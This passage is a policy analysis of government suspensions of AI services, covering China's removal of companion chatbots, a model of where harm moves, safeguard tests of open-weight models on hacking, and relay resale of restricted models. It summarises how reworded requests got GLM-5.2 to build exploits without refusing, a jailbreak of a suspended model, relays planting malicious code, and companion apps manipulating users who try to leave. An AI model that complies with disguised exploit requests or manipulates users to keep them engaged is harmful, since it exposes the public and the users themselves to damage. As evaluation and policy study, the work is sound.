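Users of Qwen and Doubao had 11 days' notice that their characters would be removed, according to the dates in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). The government had published the rules 96 days before enforcing them, so 85 days passed before the users were told. The duty to give advance notice and the right to copy chat histories took effect only on July 15.

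ByteDance gave Doubao's users until October 15 to move their characters to Maoxiang, its app for AI characters and stories, before permanently deleting them. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that the two apps' servers were not connected, which made users doubt that a transferred character would be the one they knew. Some users of the closed services tried uploading saved conversations to other apps. It is unclear whether Alibaba provided a way to save them.

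The rules did not require the companies to remove companions for adults. Maoxiang stayed open, as did the companion apps EVE and MoMood, which began checking identities. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, describes their new sign-up process. People who say they are adults must enter their name, national identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some platforms also lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

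Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the business reporters 宋 and 温 (2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*) that the large companies had dropped the feature because of compliance costs and uncertainty about the risks. People disagree about what counts as emotional interaction, so the companies preferred to remove everything that might qualify.

This explanation fits ByteDance's decision to send users to Maoxiang. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, most of whom probably wanted help with homework or office work. Keeping companions in a separate app lets ByteDance confine the identity checks and legal risk to that app. Alibaba's decision to close the feature without offering a transfer is harder to defend, since ByteDance showed that offering one was possible.

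By removing companions, the companies also ended other uses of the same feature. According to China Economic Review, people had used it to practice languages and write scenes, activities the rules do not cover unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction.

### What users said and where they went

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. She never got to say goodbye, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old graduate student named Li whose companion of almost two years was based on a video game character. She said it had pulled her out of a "spiral of self-doubt". The two may be the same person, so without further details the articles should not count as independent evidence.

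In November 2025, a woman surnamed Chen built a Doubao character to resemble an ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. They exchanged more than 35,000 messages before the shutdown, roughly 140 a day. She told Sixth Tone that the chats had become an addiction and had made it harder to move on. She was still overcome with grief when the character disappeared. She moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid another platform to recreate him, but neither version felt the same.

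Chen's account is the clearest public example of a user moving to another service. The Associated Press reported that some users deleted the apps in protest, tried to revive their companions elsewhere, or urged others to complain to the authorities. No one seems to have published figures on how many users moved, how many gave up companions, or what happened to these users afterward.

In *告别“赛博恋人”？*, a Beijing News report, 程 (2026) found 344 complaints about AI characters on a consumer site on July 15. This count does not fill the gap, because some complaints were about other things, such as the price of a membership. One self-described minor complained that an app had restricted, without warning, a companion the user had paid for. The rules now forbid companies to sell virtual partners to children, so this complaint also illustrates why regulators acted.

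There is even less evidence about foreign or self-run companions. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably do not apply to providers outside China, so users who can get around China's internet controls could switch to a foreign service. Someone with the technical skill could also give an open-weight model their old chat history and run it at home, but no one would check the user's age or respond to signs of suicide risk. It is not known whether many people have done this.

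### The case for the rules

Regulators have the strongest case on minors. The People's Daily article reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren, nearly half said they turned to AI when something was troubling them. *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (董, 2026), a commentary in the Zhejiang Daily, cites a survey by the same research center in which more than a fifth of students said they wanted to talk only to AI when they were troubled. It also cites a Wenzhou hospital team's survey of more than 40,000 schoolchildren, which found that about 13% used AI so much that it disrupted their lives.

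These surveys covered AI in general, not only companions, and they cannot show whether loneliness or AI use came first. A lonely child may turn to a chatbot because other children are unkind. Sun Hongyan, who led the 2025 survey, argues that because the chatbot always agrees, the child then finds real disagreements harder to bear and goes back to the chatbot.

Chinese media reported in 2025 that a ten-year-old girl had told a companion app her age, and that the app had sent her sexual messages and encouraged her to cut her wrists. In the United States, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the companion company Character.AI. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press that China tends to regulate before such problems spread.

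For adults, the best argument is how some companies design their products. De Freitas, whose team documented the grief of Replika's users, also studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that many apps replied with emotional manipulation and that users then stayed longer, in some cases increasing their activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. The Chinese rules require providers to end a conversation promptly when the user asks, which would stop this manipulation without taking away anyone's companion.

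### The case against abrupt removal

Chen Yu, a doctoral researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that China should improve how platforms treat these users instead of banning companions outright. If a platform closes a character, she wants it to let users mourn, save their memories and move the character elsewhere. She said that people recover only when others acknowledge their distress, and that society does not yet do this for the loss of an AI.

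Companions may also help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier study, which found that companions reduce loneliness. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that AI had supported her when she moved to a new city and knew no one her age. The regulators' published reasons are about safety and mental health, but Song shares a common suspicion that the government wants women to have children instead of virtual boyfriends. That is possible, since China's population is falling, but she gave no evidence.

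Some Chinese legal scholars support regulation but think these rules are poorly targeted. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) want regulators to consider a user's mental state when deciding who needs special protection. The present rules rely mainly on age, so they give extra help to a healthy 70-year-old but not to a severely depressed 30-year-old. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, 张 (2026) objects that general chatbots can also cause emotional dependence. A Doubao user who has lost a custom character can still confide in the ordinary Doubao assistant for five hours a day.

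### What would settle the argument

A regulator can take users' grief as proof that they had become dependent, and a critic as proof that the shutdown hurt them, so grief alone is not enough to decide who is right. Chen's experience with the copy of her ex-boyfriend supports both interpretations.

A better test would follow adults for at least six months after they lost a companion. EVE and MoMood stayed open, so researchers could compare their users with people who lost characters on Doubao or Qwen. Both groups would be asked about loneliness, sleep, thoughts of self-harm and time spent with friends. The two groups may have differed from the start, so the study would also need data from before July, such as how long each person chatted each day. The companies probably still have some of this data.

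The regulators' case would look much stronger if people who lost their companions were miserable for a month and then saw more of their friends. If they were still lonelier the following January, or had moved to services with fewer protections, the critics would have the better argument. Regulators could not use the results for adults to decide what to do about children, who need a separate study.

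## Whether a suspension reduces harm or moves it elsewhere

No one knows where most of Doubao's users went after they lost their companions, and a similar lack of information makes any suspension hard to judge. Some people stop doing whatever worried the government. Others get around the order or move to another service, which may be safer or more dangerous. Whether a suspension reduces harm depends largely on the few people who cause most of it, and they may also be the most determined to continue.

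### A simple account of harm

Suppose that every user of a service causes the same amount of harm in a week, $h_0$. After a suspension, a share $c$ of users circumvent the order and cause as much harm as before. A share $s$ move to a safer service, where each causes $h_s$, and a share $m$ move to a less safeguarded alternative, where each causes $h_m$. Everyone else stops. Harm falls during the suspension if

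$$c + s\,\frac{h_s}{h_0} + m\,\frac{h_m}{h_0} < 1$$

The left side is the harm during the suspension as a fraction of the harm before it.

Take an invented service with 1,000 users. When the government suspends it, 200 people get around the order, 200 move to a service that is half as harmful, 200 move to a less safeguarded one, and 400 stop. If the less safeguarded service is x times as harmful as the original, the condition becomes

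0.2 + (0.2 × 0.5) + 0.2x < 1, so x < 3.5

At twice the original harm per user, the order reduces total harm by 30%. At five times, it increases total harm by 30%.

A worldwide withdrawal like that of Fable 5 is almost impossible to circumvent, since a VPN cannot reach a model that the provider has switched off. If the 200 people in the example who circumvent the order stopped instead, the order would reduce harm as long as x stayed below 4.5.

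The harm a service can do depends on its ability as well as its safeguards. A model that complies with every hacking request but writes poor code may be less dangerous than one that refuses 99 requests in 100 but carries out the other expertly.

### When the worst users react differently

A few people often cause much of the harm. Fontana and colleagues found 839 users making sexualized images with Grok, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases.

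Suppose that ten of the 1,000 users in the example cause all the harm. The other 990 split up as before, but the ten are more determined. Five of them get around the order, four move to the less safeguarded service, and one stops. The condition is now

0.5 + 0.4x < 1, so x < 1.25

The order backfires if the less safeguarded service is even slightly more dangerous than the original. A survey of all 1,000 users would not reveal this. It would show about 20% circumventing the order and about 20% moving to each kind of service, and putting those shares into the formula would still give a threshold of about 3.5. The formula needs each group's share of the harm rather than its share of users, and no one seems to have measured that for a suspended AI service.

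Making an abusive picture with Grok took one public reply, so many of the people who did it were probably acting on impulse. Suppose that, of ten such users, eight give up once the feature is suspended, one circumvents the suspension and one moves to another service. The order then reduces total harm if the other service is less than nine times as harmful as Grok. A suspension should therefore work better against casual abuse than against hacking, which already takes effort and skill.

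### Lost benefits and lasting improvements

The formula covers only harm, and only while the service is offline. A fuller account subtracts the useful work that people can no longer do and adds any lasting improvements the provider makes in order to return. Let $H$ be the weekly harm before the order, $R$ the left side of the inequality above, $T$ the length of the suspension in weeks, $B$ the weekly value of the lost benefits, and $I$ the later harm that the improvements prevent. The net benefit of the order is

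$$T\,[H(1-R) - B] + I$$

With invented figures of 100 for $H$, 0.7 for $R$ and 40 for $B$, a three-week suspension prevents 90 units of harm and removes 120 units of benefit. Without any improvements, it does 30 units more harm than good.

The lost benefits should include only what people cannot do as well with a substitute. By that measure, the developers in Hua's study lost little when they switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Security teams that lost Mythos 5 probably lost more. If a team finds a software flaw three weeks late, attackers have three more weeks to find it first, so losing the model can cause the same kind of harm the order was meant to prevent.

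The improvements can outweigh everything else because they continue after the service returns. If the provider's changes prevent five units of harm a week for a year, $I$ is 260 and the order reduces harm by a net 230 units. But if the provider would have made the same changes on its own four weeks later, only four weeks of that benefit, or 20 units, are due to the order, and it increases harm by a net 10 units. This makes it hard to credit the June order with Fable 5's new classifier, or the Southeast Asian blocks with X's limits on Grok, because both companies were already under pressure to act.

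Some users may also never come back. If 5% of users stay on a service that is twice as harmful, they add about five units of harm a week, enough to cancel the improvement.

### How well the likely substitutes block misuse

Tests of safeguards give some idea of $h_m$. The most useful for the June order are tests of Chinese open-weight models on hacking, since these models are strong, cheap and cannot be withdrawn once released.

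CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or other offensive work. K3 was less capable than the best American models but more capable than any other open-weight model at the time. The testers also gave it a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed.

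The most detailed public test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model was an obvious alternative to Fable 5 because it came out just after Fable 5 went offline. The results depend heavily on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. Public jailbreaks did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave the model ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

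An attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose, so the ten exploit tasks are probably the better guide to what a competent attacker could get from the model. CAISI also considers its results a lower bound on the risk, because people who run the model on their own machines can remove its refusals entirely.

GLM-5.2 was also less capable. CAISI measured the models' hacking ability with two sets of tasks. ExploitBench supplies known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. CTF-Archive consists of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off the American models' filters for these tests:

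| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Mythos Preview was an earlier model in Anthropic's Mythos series. As a rough illustration, assume that the help an attacker gets is proportional to the ExploitBench score, and that GLM-5.2 never refuses. GLM-5.2 then becomes the better choice once safeguards block more than about 63% of what the Mythos model could do for the attacker:

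1 − 21.4 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 0.63

This suggests that the order affected two kinds of attacker differently. Fable 5's filters would have hindered most attackers without a jailbreak, so they had little reason to use it for hacking and were better off with an open-weight model whether or not the government acted. An attacker with a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's full ability would have lost a much stronger tool. Weaker models could match the results of Amazon's jailbreak, so the order could have prevented serious harm only if someone had, or would soon have found, a better one.

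Older DeepSeek models did worse on safeguards. According to an article in Just Security, one of them complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. The article's author wants the United States to restrict Chinese AI, but is summarizing published tests. CAISI also estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI's findings warrant some caution because it belongs to the department that issued the order against Anthropic and has to judge foreign competitors of American companies. However, its report on GLM-5.2 includes several favorable results. For example, none of the 31 public attacks it tried could hijack the model through a planted email, calendar entry or document. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai's hosted version may have extra filters that the tests did not cover.

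These evaluations are of little use for judging the other suspensions. For sexualized images, the mainstream alternatives to Grok were mostly safer, as the refusals from ChatGPT and Gemini showed. But specialist "nudification" apps are made to produce the pictures that Grok's critics objected to. Where users lost AI companions, the relevant test would be how a service treats a lonely or suicidal user, which a hacking score doesn't measure.

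### What users did when US states required age checks

Better data on where users go when a service becomes unavailable come from outside AI. Since January 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all users, including adults, in nearly all of those states. Two large competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. For adults in the states Pornhub blocked, the effect was much like a suspension of one popular service.

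*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) uses Google search data to estimate the effect of age-verification laws. It compares states that passed a law with a "synthetic control", a blend of other states used to estimate what would have happened without the law. After three months, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, while searches for a large non-complying site were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

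These figures show that people both switched and looked for ways around the block, but they cannot be used as $c$ and $m$ because each percentage has a different starting point. If people had been making 1,000 searches a day for the complying site and 300 for the other one, daily searches would have fallen by 510 for the first and risen by only 144 for the second. Some people who searched for a VPN may also not have used one.

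Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had data that can give such shares. They followed the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 Americans whose locations they knew independently of their internet connections, so visits through a VPN still appeared in the right state. They then compared states with a block to states without one. Before the laws, half of the time that people spent on the 25 biggest pornography sites was on sites that never complied, and the laws had no obvious way to reduce it. The other half, on sites that did comply, divided as follows:

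| What happened to time on complying sites | Share |
|---|---|
| Continued, probably through a VPN | 59% |
| Moved to non-complying sites | 21% |
| Stopped | 21% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. With $c$ at 0.59, $m$ at 0.21 and no safer service, the formula gives a threshold of about 2. If an hour on a non-complying site did more than twice as much harm as an hour on Pornhub, the laws would have increased harm among these users. The study measured time, not harm, so its results can't show whether this happened.

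Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches that Lang and colleagues found, but Brown and colleagues estimate that total time on all pornography sites fell by only 8%. A government that judged an AI suspension by traffic to the suspended service could overestimate the fall in total AI use by a similar margin.

Two more of their findings probably carry over to chatbots. People adapted quickly, with little change after the first week, and they moved almost entirely to the two big competitors. If chatbot users do the same, most will end up with another well-known company, and the effect on harm will depend on how good that company's safeguards are. People looking for something that well-known companies refuse to provide could behave differently.

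The amount of circumvention seen with Pornhub is a poor guide to how much would follow a chatbot's suspension. Pornhub needs no account, so a VPN is enough to get in, but a chatbot company can require more. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic requires a phone number, a foreign bank card and a matching billing address to keep out users in mainland China, and since April 2026 it has asked some users for photo identification and a live selfie. The Pornhub data also leave out minors, the group the laws were written for, and visits in a browser's private mode, which may be a large part of the total.

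The age-check laws are also permanent, whereas someone who expects a chatbot back within weeks might wait. Software that calls a model will not switch to another until someone changes it. The studies by Lang and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues are therefore good evidence that harm can move elsewhere, but weak evidence of how much would move during a suspension.

### Resold access to ChatGPT and Claude in China

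Strict account checks do not end circumvention. In China, where people cannot get ChatGPT or Claude directly, a trade in resold access has developed. The seller runs a "relay", a server abroad connected to a pool of accounts with American AI companies, and gives each customer a key to it. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) cites one operator's estimate that starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $300 to $700). Some sellers charge less than a tenth of the official price, which is usually possible only with free trial credit, stolen cards or other abuses.

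This trade is a response to long-standing restrictions by American companies and by China, not to a sudden suspension, so it is better evidence of what might follow from a year-long suspension than from a three-week one.

Relays can be worse for users than a VPN, because the operator can read and alter everything that passes through. The UC Santa Barbara researcher Liu Hanzhi and colleagues tested more than 400 relays and found that nine, about 2%, inserted malicious code into the model's answers. A programmer who runs such code can lose control of a computer. On June 8, 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays passed off weak models as strong ones, kept customers' data and sold it, or planted back doors, according to CCTV News' *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险* (2026). The ministry also objected that relays sent data abroad without the required security review.

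By then the police had begun to act. In May, a relay operator in Shanghai said publicly that he had spent 37 days in detention for obtaining access to models illegally and expected to be convicted. The technology blog 脑极体 (2026) reported in *AI中转站的生死一梦* that by mid-August, police and internet regulators had shut down some relays and detained or taken other criminal measures against their operators. People in the trade gave the blog a rough estimate that 60–70% of the relays findable online had disappeared within three months.

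The crackdown probably caused only part of that. The same article says that many relays last one to three months anyway and then return under a new address, and that a security team found over 70% of a group of relay sites gone after half a year. If sites normally close at a steady rate that leaves 30% after six months, about 55% would be left after three:

√0.30 ≈ 0.55

So about 45% might have disappeared in three months without any police action. This is a crude estimate, partly because the security team's six-month period may have overlapped with the crackdown.

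Later evidence suggests that the trade survived. Markovic (2026) reported in Help Net Security that the security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays serving users in China and confirmed 10,867 in eight days, and that the count later passed 80,000. In October, someone who worked in an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. Neither source shows whether the trade was smaller than in May, because no one seems to have made the same count earlier.

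Large companies have other ways to reach a restricted service. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that ByteDance and Ant Group used Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic was stepping up efforts to detect such use.

In the simple account, circumvention left harm unchanged. The use of relays suggests that it can increase harm, because users take on new risks and the provider can no longer monitor them. If each circumventer in the first example became 1.5 times as harmful, the order would increase total harm once the less safeguarded service was more than 3 times as harmful, instead of 3.5 times.

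### The argument for stopping a service at once

An abrupt stop makes the most sense when harm is building up quickly. CCDH estimated that Grok produced 190 sexualized images a minute. At that rate, a seven-day wind-down would have allowed about 1.9 million more. Advance notice can also increase misuse in the short term, because people planning it have a reason to hurry. A worldwide halt to Grok's image editing on the first day would have spared many victims, and few casual users would have looked for another tool.

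Speed also matters when officials cannot yet tell how serious a danger is. Suppose they see a 2% chance that attackers will use a flaw in a model to do $10 billion of damage before anyone can fix it. The expected damage is $200 million. If the suspension costs users and the provider $50 million a day, it is worth up to four days of caution:

0.02 × $10 billion ÷ $50 million = 4

The argument supports a sudden order much better than a long one. Four days might be enough to test the flaw properly, and the government could then lift the order or justify a longer one. But if half the attackers would do the same damage with another model, the suspension would prevent only half the expected loss, which would justify only two days.

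A suspension also gives a government leverage, because the provider loses customers every day it waits. OpenAI was in touch with the Garante within three days of the block and changed its service within a month. Ofcom, which investigated X without blocking it, still had no findings after nine months. This leverage fails if the provider does not want the market, as with DeepSeek in Italy. A suspension may also lead to assurances that don't stop the harm, since Grok was still making abusive images weeks after X had reassured three governments.

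### The argument against

The most serious objection is that the people a government worries about can switch to other models, and it has become more convincing as open-weight models have improved. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. An attacker who lost access to a leading American model could therefore switch to one about four months behind the models on public sale, with weaker safeguards and no one monitoring its use. The suspension would deny the attacker only the difference in capability between the two models.

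There is little sign that ordinary users moved to riskier services in June. Most of Hua's labelled users stayed with Anthropic, and the growth in Chinese models mostly had other causes. But attackers would be a tiny part of the traffic, so neither finding shows whether they moved.

A provider that loses its users can no longer see what they are doing. On its own service, it can notice someone trying one jailbreak after another, close the account and warn others. A relay mixes many customers together, and one Chinese operator said that dozens of people might share an account in a day. In Team Cymru's data, 17 relays sent about 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they received. Markovic notes that this could be automated copying of the model's abilities, but the researchers could not see the requests. The traffic may also be innocent, because a coding assistant submits whole files with each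 question and so sends far more than it gets back. Anthropic would have a better chance of telling copying from ordinary coding if these customers had direct accounts.

How much harm monitoring prevents is unknown. Some monitoring is still possible when users go through relays, since Team Cymru gave the AI companies the addresses it found, but running an open-weight model at home produces no traffic to find.

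The June order may also have made companies less willing to tell the government about flaws, as Ben Murphy warned. Imagine a company that earns $10 million a day from a model and believes that reporting a jailbreak carries a 10% chance of a 19-day suspension. The report has an expected cost of $19 million:

0.10 × 19 × $10 million = $19 million

A company could avoid that by fixing the flaw quietly, but someone else may report it first. In June, Amazon, not Anthropic, alerted officials in Washington. Officials may also treat a company more harshly if they catch it hiding a problem than if it had reported the problem itself.

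A suspension may also discourage companies from reporting flaws to the government. Amazon's warning helped bring about an order that cut off its own cloud customers, so a business partner or customer that finds the next jailbreak may tell only the provider. CAISI could check for this effect by comparing the number and severity of flaws that companies and outside researchers reported to it in the months before and after June. A fall would be hard to interpret if models had also become harder to break, but it would support Murphy's warning if partners reported fewer flaws while independent researchers kept finding them at the same rate.

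## How suspension orders and the conditions for return are designed

Much of the harm from a suspension depends on whom the order cuts off, how much warning they get and what the provider has to do to restore the service. The table compares the main cases. It also includes the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems, which involved many of the same choices, although it was a customer's refusal to use a product rather than a suspension order.

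| Case | Trigger | Evidence disclosed | Scope | Notice | Exemptions | Conditions of return | Duration | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak and privacy failings | Published order | People in Italy | None | None | Nine, set after 12 days | 4 weeks | Italian courts |
| Replika, Italy | Unsuitable replies to children | Published order, citing press tests | People in Italy | None | None | Six, set after 140 days | Over 5 months | Italian courts |
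| DeepSeek, Italy | Poor answers about data use | Published order | People in Italy | None | None | None stated | Apparently still in force | Italian courts |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Privacy failings | Findings published after ten weeks | New downloads | Agreed with DeepSeek | Existing users | Privacy fixes | 72 days | Not needed |
| Grok, Southeast Asia | Sexualized images | The images were public | Grok in three countries | Two warnings in Malaysia | None | Safeguards; in practice, promises | 5 to 22 days | Unclear |
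| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | A jailbreak | None by the government | Foreign nationals; in effect, everyone | None in the order | Approved organizations, after two weeks | Negotiated in private | 19 days for Fable 5 | Federal courts; no ruling |
| Companion chatbots, China | Risks to minors, and dependence | Published rules | Human-like companions | 96 days | Most work, education and customer service | Following the rules | Permanent | Unclear |
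| Claude, Pentagon | Dispute over contract terms | Reasons reviewed in court | Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | Up to 180 days | Contractors' other work | Unclear | Still in force | Federal courts; split rulings |

In Italy, the timing of the conditions greatly affected how long users waited. OpenAI got its list 12 days after the order and reported meeting the urgent conditions 17 days later. Luka, which makes Replika, got its list after 140 days and reported meeting it 22 days later, so most of the extra wait for Replika's users came before Luka received its conditions. Luka caused part of that delay by taking until March 31 to ask the Garante to lift the order, but a regulator could still avoid much of the wait by including conditions in the order.

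### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The dispute began when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their products, and Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Defense Department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

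The exclusion applies to the military's own use of Claude and to contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. A contractor can therefore keep using Claude for its other customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court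 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

The 180 days gave military units time to replace a tool they had built into their work. But the department was also willing to leave the tool in its systems for up to six months despite calling it a significant risk. The delay is defensible if the feared harm was gradual and sudden removal could disrupt operations. The same reasoning applied to security teams that depended on Mythos 5, but the June order gave them no time to replace it.

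The 180-day phase-out ended on September 2, which was 23 days before the Washington ruling. Even a long wind-down therefore does not guarantee that a judge will rule before customers have to switch.

### Narrower measures

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of alternatives to a full shutdown. It recommends that AI companies prepare graded responses in case a released model proves dangerous. Before shutting the model down, a company could block particular users, limit how often people use it, switch off some of its abilities or ban certain uses. These measures require control over access, so the paper excludes open-weight models.

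Car regulators already let manufacturers fix a product while it stays in use. Perez describes the 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, in which a software update added driver alerts and restrictions while every car stayed on the road.

Disabling one function of a service lets people keep using the rest. This would have suited Grok, where the harm came from image editing and most public conversations contained no image. It suits Fable 5 less well, because a filter cannot reliably distinguish people who want to fix a flaw from people who want to exploit it. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions as well as coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

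An order that restricts only minors spares adults only if the provider can tell the two groups apart. Luka, the developer of Replika, could not do so in 2023, which is partly why Italian adults lost access to the service when children did.

Closing a service to new users disrupts people least, since no one loses a tool they already depend on. But it leaves current users exposed to the harmful practice, as South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek did. A regulator could fix this by also ordering the company to end the practice for current users.

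### Wind-down periods

A wind-down period gives people time to test a fallback, finish their work and save their data. It also allows any harm from the service to continue in the meantime and gives advance notice to anyone planning misuse.

A suspension order can set different deadlines for new and ongoing activities. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the order took effect immediately, but planes already in the air could complete their "soonest planned landing", Perez notes. An AI order could similarly bar new requests at once but give running tasks an hour to reach a safe stopping point. This would help a company whose AI agent is halfway through moving a customer database. But the running tasks could include the attack that officials wanted to stop, so officials would need the power to end particular tasks immediately.

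Users of companion chatbots need more time, but their conversations don't have to continue during it. A provider could end conversations on the first day and give people three months to download their histories or move a character elsewhere. This would protect users from further harm and let them keep what they value, though they would still lose the chatbot.

### Exemptions for critical users

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with no warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that countries without leading AI companies negotiate guarantees of access in advance. A British security team, for example, could then keep using Mythos 5 during a suspension aimed at other users. The guarantee would depend on Washington's willingness to honor it in an emergency, but breaking a written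 promise to an ally would at least have diplomatic consequences.

Exemptions can also preserve the risk that a suspension is meant to remove. A blanket exemption for companies that run essential infrastructure would probably have kept Mythos available to the South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. A safer design would name each exempt organization and let officials revoke one exemption without ending the others.

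Perez would reduce the need for exemptions by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running during an AI interruption. They would have to be able to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water, though not necessarily at their usual speed. This protects the public whatever causes the interruption. However, institutions would have to pay for staff and procedures they may never use, and the skills may fade without practice.

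### Staged reopening and staged release

Airlines could fly the grounded 737 MAX again only after making a specified set of corrections. The regulator set no date for the plane's return, which depended on removing the known danger, not on finishing the accident investigation. It lifted the ban after 20 months.

A staged return restores access first to the people who need it most and exposes remaining faults while few people are affected. The return of Mythos 5 partly followed this pattern, with approved American organizations regaining access four days before the government lifted the controls. But officials choose who goes first, which can give those companies an advantage over competitors.

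Before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, OpenAI limited the new models to approved partners at the government's request. Perez cites press reports that date the limited release to June 26 and the wider one to July 9, about two weeks later. DeepLearning.AI calls this preview "government-mandated", but Perez says the government's leverage rested on voluntary testing agreements that date from 2024, and that OpenAI complied under protest.

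A delay disrupts users much less than a recall. No one had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet, so the delay broke no one's software. A similar delay might also have prevented the June order, since Amazon's researchers needed only two days to find the Fable 5 jailbreak. If they had received the model two weeks before the public did, Anthropic could have added its filter before release.

A preview before release cannot catch every flaw, because a few approved partners will try fewer things than millions of users. It also delays the benefits of every model, including those that would have caused no trouble. A company that agrees to a "voluntary" request under pressure has no formal decision to challenge. A fixed time limit, such as the 30 days of early government access in the June 2 executive order, would at least stop a preview from becoming an indefinite ban.

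### A duty to publish reasons

When a government publishes its reasons for a suspension, the provider knows what to fix and outsiders can judge whether the order makes sense. The Garante explained its legal objections in its order against ChatGPT, so OpenAI could start work before it received the conditions for return. Anthropic, by contrast, had to fly staff to Washington to learn what the government wanted.

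Stated reasons also give a court something to review. Perez recounts the six-month ban on deepwater drilling the US government imposed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. A judge blocked it because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the judge's ruling. So a duty to give reasons can expose a weak order without stopping officials from repeating it.

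A suspension order that describes a jailbreak in detail could teach people to use it. Officials could avoid this by giving the technical details only to the provider and the reviewing court. In the public version, they would still have to explain what kind of harm they fear, what sort of evidence they have and why a narrower measure would not work.

### What a provider has to build beforehand

A provider can comply narrowly only if it already has the means to do so:

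| Order | What the provider needs | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Location checks | OpenAI could block Italy |
| Minors only | Age checks | Luka had none in February 2023 |
| Foreign nationals only | Citizenship checks | Anthropic had none that worked in real time |
| One function | A separate switch for it | X could limit Grok's image generation |
| Removal, with time to save data | Export of chats and characters | ByteDance offered a transfer; Alibaba apparently did not |
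| One model | A tested fallback | Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running |

The switches also have to work for customers who reach the model through another company. If a reseller sends all its traffic from one account, the provider may have to cut off all of the reseller's customers to block one. The reseller could instead attach an anonymous label to each customer's requests, so that the provider can block one customer without learning their name.

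How quickly a provider can carry out an order also matters. Perez points to a 2022 Microsoft standard that requires developers to describe how to roll back a system or turn off a feature, and how long each takes to reach every place the system runs. A provider that has measured these times can tell a regulator which changes it can make within an hour. Without those measurements, the quickest way to comply may be to switch everything off.

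### The privacy cost of identity checks

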